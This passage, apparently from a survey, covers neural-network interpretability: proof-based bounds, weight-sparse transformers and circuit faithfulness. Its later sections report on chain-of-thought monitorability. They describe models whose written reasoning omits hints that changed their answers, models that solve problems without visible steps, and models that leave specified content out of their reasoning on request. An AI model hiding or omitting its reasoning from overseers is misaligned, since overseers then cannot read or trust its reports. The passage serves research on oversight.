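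The tightness of the bounds also depended on how accurate the explanation was. Some proofs assume that attention scores follow a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. Among proofs of the same length, bounds were tighter for networks that fit this pattern more closely.

Small unexplained effects can ruin a guarantee. For example, a network calculates attention scores by multiplying several matrices, and simplifying their product leaves only a small error. But in one proof, simplifying each matrix before multiplying made the worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

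A provable bound also lets researchers compare explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two teams that published plausible but incompatible explanations of the same network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four kinds of explanation using criteria from the philosophy of science, and judged compact proofs promising because they take many of the criteria into account. Jaburi had written part of one of Gross and colleagues' proofs.

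### Bounding a layer that calculates an integral

Gross and colleagues studied transformers without feedforward layers. Yip and colleagues extended the approach to the feedforward layer of pizza networks. They explain this layer as approximating an integral with thin rectangles.

Their error bound relies on the fact that the slope of the curve is never steeper than 2. If a rectangle of width w has the same height as the curve at its midpoint, its area differs from the true area by at most

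2 · (w/2)² = w²/2.

If every rectangle has width w, 2π/w of them cover the circle, so the total error is at most πw. This bound holds for every pair of inputs and every possible answer, because the limit on the slope is the same for all of them.

In a trained network, the rectangles have different widths, and their heights do not always match the curve at the midpoint. The full calculation allows for both, and for small mismatches between the angles in each unit's input and output weights.

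Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks to see how often the explanation holds. In 100 of them, every hidden unit had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, which the explanation requires. These 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total, and the actual errors were below 10% for 295 of those frequencies. The median error bound for those 295 was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive bound.

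The bounds are loose because they add up the rectangles' errors as if all had the same sign. Overestimates in one region partly cancel underestimates in the next, but the researchers do not know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently.

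## Applying the idea to language models

Researchers have so far verified only networks with a single task and a correct answer that someone could define exactly. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in almost any text, and nobody can write a complete specification for that task. People can specify only parts of it, such as the rule that a string that opens with a double quote must close with one.

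Many behaviors in a language model also share the same weights. The network that He and colleagues trained on seven graph algorithms already reused connections across related tasks, and a language model must fit far more tasks into its weights. Language models are also harder to restrict. Two states per node are enough for breadth-first search, but a similar limit could make a language model much less capable or much more expensive to train.

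Two architectural choices might still help. Designers can limit the number of connections in a model so that people can trace what it computes. They can also limit how much the model computes before it has to output text, so that people can read some of its intermediate steps.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has just a few connections, whereas a neuron in an ordinary (dense) transformer is connected to every number in the residual stream.

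Instead of encouraging zeros with a penalty, as Nerem and colleagues did, Gao and colleagues enforce the number of non-zero weights directly:

1. Update all the weights as in ordinary training.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the weights with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same share.
3. Repeat. The updates still apply to zeroed weights, so one can return if it grows larger than a weight that survived.

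The share of nonzero weights starts at 100% and usually falls steadily over the first half of training. The models also pass on only the largest quarter of the values at many points in each layer. A table of how likely each token is to follow another stays dense. People can easily interpret this table, and it means the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs.

To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. They gave each node an on-off gate. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream. Closing a gate fixes the node at its average value over the training text. They then trained the gates to keep as few nodes as possible while reaching a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about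 86%.

The researchers then compared a sparse and a dense model with similar pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts the text it trains on. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged the full model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

### How one model closes a string

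In one task, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quote that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

1. The first feedforward layer computes two numbers at each token. The "quote detector" is positive for both `("` and `('`. The "quote type" is positive for `("` and negative for `('`.
2. At the last token, an attention head looks for a position where the detector is positive and copies the quote type from there. A positive value produces `")` and a negative one produces `')`.

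Here is the computation for `print('hi`, with simplified numbers:

| | print | (' | hi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote detector | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Quote type | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Attention from the last token | about 0 | about 1 | about 0 |

The head copies a value of about −1, so the model closes the string with `')`.

This description assumes that the head attends to the same thing whatever the current token is. To test this, the researchers replaced the head's query, the part of the attention score that depends on the current token, with a constant. This raised the loss on ordinary training text by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. The assumption is therefore a good approximation but not exact.

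A second circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another head checks whether the average is above a threshold. The average depends on length, so two open brackets among 20 tokens give the same average as one among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did close such lists with only one bracket. Long nested lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

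The sparse model's circuit was readable enough to show that its algorithm is wrong, which is a useful result but not a proof of correctness. The C-RASP program for balanced brackets avoids the algorithm's error by comparing two counts.

### What sparsity costs

In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but raises the pretraining loss. Widening the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* presents this as a sign that larger models could be both capable and interpretable. However, Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still lists this as a problem.

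Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights do not form such blocks. On the H100, a common AI chip, the units for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while all the other units together perform about 60 trillion. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues expect that it will never close and that nobody will train a sparse frontier model.

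They therefore tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal values before every attention and feedforward layer. The training rewards the pair for predicting text well when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

In one test, the dense model read a string that opened with a double quote. The researchers changed the sparse model's quote-type value to the one for a single quote, and translated this change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon. Both tests used a four-layer dense model, so they are only early evidence that bridges can explain larger models.

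### Whether the circuits are faithful

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but mostly not on the third. The circuits also sometimes misrepresented what the full model did.

One experiment used a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed a circuit of about 10 nodes. Switching off the right nodes can therefore produce a behavior that the full model does not have.

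In another experiment, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The two names in the pruning data always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using only the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs found a circuit that failed when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those same-gender sentences, so it could not have relied on that shortcut.

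Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not that sparse training is. Drori also switched nodes off by setting them to zero instead of their average value, which made the circuits smaller but possibly less faithful.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters across all the text a model might read, without pruning the model for a particular task. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions meant to identify those places, such as one that checks whether the current token is `import` or `from`.

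A function's score is calculated by restoring the weight at only some positions. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units. Restoring it only where the function is true lowers the loss by 9 units, which is 90% of the increase. Restoring it only where the function is false lowers the loss by 1 unit, or 10%. The score is the smaller of 90% and 100% − 10%, so here it is 90%. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 75% and is true at no more than half of all positions.

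The researchers tested two sparse and two dense models. The table shows the percentage of non-zero weights that passed when the researchers scored the functions on the text used to write them, on new text, and on ten new samples with a stricter statistical test.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
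| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative, because their architectures differ only in sparsity. Without the new text, the dense models would have seemed fairly interpretable. Changing which language model wrote the functions shifted the percentages by up to about 30 points, but the four models always came out in the same order.

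Even in the best case, 85% of the non-zero weights did not pass the strictest test. Some may have a simple role that these functions could not express, since most of the functions used only one or two tokens. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best function that used only the current token scored −0.98, while one that could use tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83. A passing function also shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

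### Larger models and cheaper kinds of sparsity

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with 415.7 million weights, of which between 0% and 90% were set to zero. The models learned to choose the next step of short logical proofs, a much narrower task than predicting ordinary text. Sheng and Fu compared the circuits of a dense model with those of a model that had 75% of its weights set to zero.

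The two circuits seemed to use many of the same attention heads, but the overlap fell sharply when the researchers chose at random among heads with equal scores. When they compared groups of connections instead, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance. A claim that two models share a circuit can therefore depend on the methods used to extract and compare the circuits.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) keeps the weights dense but limits how many neurons can be active at once. In the paper's main model, a five-layer transformer trained on children's stories, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feedforward layer are active at each token. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could predict when the neuron was active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

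Keeping the loss the same while reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required layers only about 2.3 times as wide. But each neuron can still read from and write to the whole residual stream, so knowing what a neuron responds to does not make its connections easy to trace.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from a trained dense model and approximate a weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. This creates a new set of units between A and B, each connected to a few inputs and a few outputs. They replaced one matrix in a model with 27 billion weights. They also replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in the small version of GPT-2, which then needed some further training. This method avoids training a sparse model from scratch, but AB only approximates W, so someone verifying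 the original model would have to bound the difference.

None of these readable circuits is a proof. The string-closing circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections that its four main components have to the rest of the network. A proof would have to show that the other 32, and all the nodes outside the circuit, cannot change the answer on any allowed input. Bounding these effects could weaken the guarantee, as with Gross and colleagues' one-layer transformers. Gao and colleagues write that their circuits also fall short of a stricter empirical standard, in which each supposedly irrelevant value is replaced with values from other text instead of only with its average.

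### Fixed depth and visible reasoning

The second architectural choice concerns the steps that a model writes out. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before it produces the next token. It probably cannot track five objects through an arbitrarily long series of rearrangements in one pass, but it can write down the current order after each move and work out the next order from it. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down the steps of a hard math problem. Researchers call the written steps a chain of thought.

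Text also limits what one step can pass to the next. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while 5,000 internal numbers of 16 bits each can hold 80,000 bits. The discrete states in Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's graph network impose a similar limit, but their hints gave each state a fixed meaning, while a language model need not use a word in its ordinary sense.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that developers should try to keep models' written reasoning readable. They argued that if a task needs more steps in sequence than a model's layers allow, some of the reasoning has to pass through the text, where people can read it. Models also learn from human writing, so they tend to reason in ordinary language. They warned that this opportunity is fragile, because further training could make the text less readable and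 new architectures could let models reason without it. They recommended that developers measure how readable a model's reasoning is and consider the results when deciding how to train and release models.

Two kinds of architecture could remove a language model's need to write out intermediate steps. A looped transformer can run 50 layers four times before producing a token, which allows as many sequential operations as 200 layers. A latent-reasoning model passes its internal numbers from one step to the next instead of choosing a token. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained such models on parity, graph reachability and addition, using only final answers and gradually harder problems. Their models did at least as well as earlier latent-reasoning methods that needed intermediate steps as training data.

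Looping improved length generalization on small tasks, and repeating one fixed update made recurrent networks easy to describe as state machines. But nobody can yet extract such a machine from a language model, and looping there moves steps out of the text and into numbers that people cannot read.

### Where visible reasoning stands in late 2026

Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the text can leave out what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. This does not refute Korbak and colleagues' argument, because following a hint takes little computation and their argument covers only tasks that are too long to do without writing.

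More recent models can also do longer tasks without writing out any steps. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they could rarely do so over tens of thousands of words.

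The architecture may be part of the reason. In September 2026, *The Information* reported that Astra uses a looped design. Hashim reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny this but said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, the model must still write down much of its reasoning on long problems. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, questions whether looping has anything to do with hiding a chain of thought.

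The depth figure and the test result measure different things. Depth limits how many operations a model can perform in sequence, but better training may let the model do more with each operation. A developer's models could therefore need to write less even if their depth stays constant.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) concluded that several properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than its authors had expected.

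### Verified modules inside larger systems

Another option is to leave the language model unchanged and have it pass certain tasks to a small verified module. Mohsenvand's networks for family relationships work this way. A language model turns each sentence into a statement such as "Ann is a parent of Ben".

The proof covers every list of statements that meets its assumptions, whatever its length. It does not cover the steps on either side of the module:

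- The language model may misread a sentence or overlook one.
- It may answer the question itself without using the module.
- It may report the module's answer incorrectly.

When a language model translates text into statements for a module that has been proven correct, translation errors can easily outweigh the benefit of the proof. If the model translates each sentence correctly 99% of the time, and errors are independent, it translates all the sentences in a 20-sentence text correctly only 82% of the time. The module's answer will be correct for the statements it receives, but these may differ from what the text says.

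Ordinary software can close some of these gaps. It can send every question of a certain kind to the module, copy the answer directly to the user, and reject statements that violate the proof's assumptions, such as statements that make someone their own ancestor. It cannot prove that a translated statement means the same as the original English sentence, because nobody has a formal specification of what English sentences mean. A user can at least check the translated statements by reading them.

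A verified module also has to be better than an ordinary program. For addition or shortest paths, programmers already have short, fast programs with known proofs, so a trained network only adds work. A learned module makes more sense when people can check a solution but do not know how to write a program that finds one. So far, most verified networks do tasks that people already knew how to program.

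### The objection from scale

Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods with human knowledge built in. If this continues, restricted architectures will fall further behind, and the systems that most need verification will not have been designed for it. The cost of weight sparsity supports this view, since few developers would pay 100 times as much for the same ability.

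The evidence from graph algorithms is more mixed. Networks trained without hints, which are a form of built-in knowledge, now have the best average scores on the CLRS-30 benchmark. This fits Sutton's argument. But these networks still have knowledge built into their architectures. FloydNet, for example, follows the Floyd-Warshall algorithm.

Gao and colleagues accept that sparse models will not replace frontier models. They suggest training a series of sparse models, up to about the ability of GPT-3, and looking for patterns that also occur in dense models. To reduce the computation needed, they also suggest using a bridged sparse model to explain a dense model only on a narrow, important set of inputs, such as those related to deception. Both suggestions depend on sparse and dense models working in similar ways. The evidence for this is still indirect. The same tokens are hard for both kinds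 of model to predict, and the long-list trick causes errors in both.

Another reply is that sparse models do not always need more computation. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that when training data are limited, sparse models can match dense ones with 8 to 10 times fewer arithmetic operations. But that study concerns efficiency, not readable circuits, and the smaller number of operations may not reduce running time by a similar factor on current chips.

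*Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that more capable AI should not come at the expense of people's ability to examine it. For weight sparsity, following that principle would mean adding an expensive restriction. For visible reasoning, developers can keep the fixed depth that ordinary transformers already have. This requires no new method, but it gives up whatever performance looping or latent reasoning would have added.
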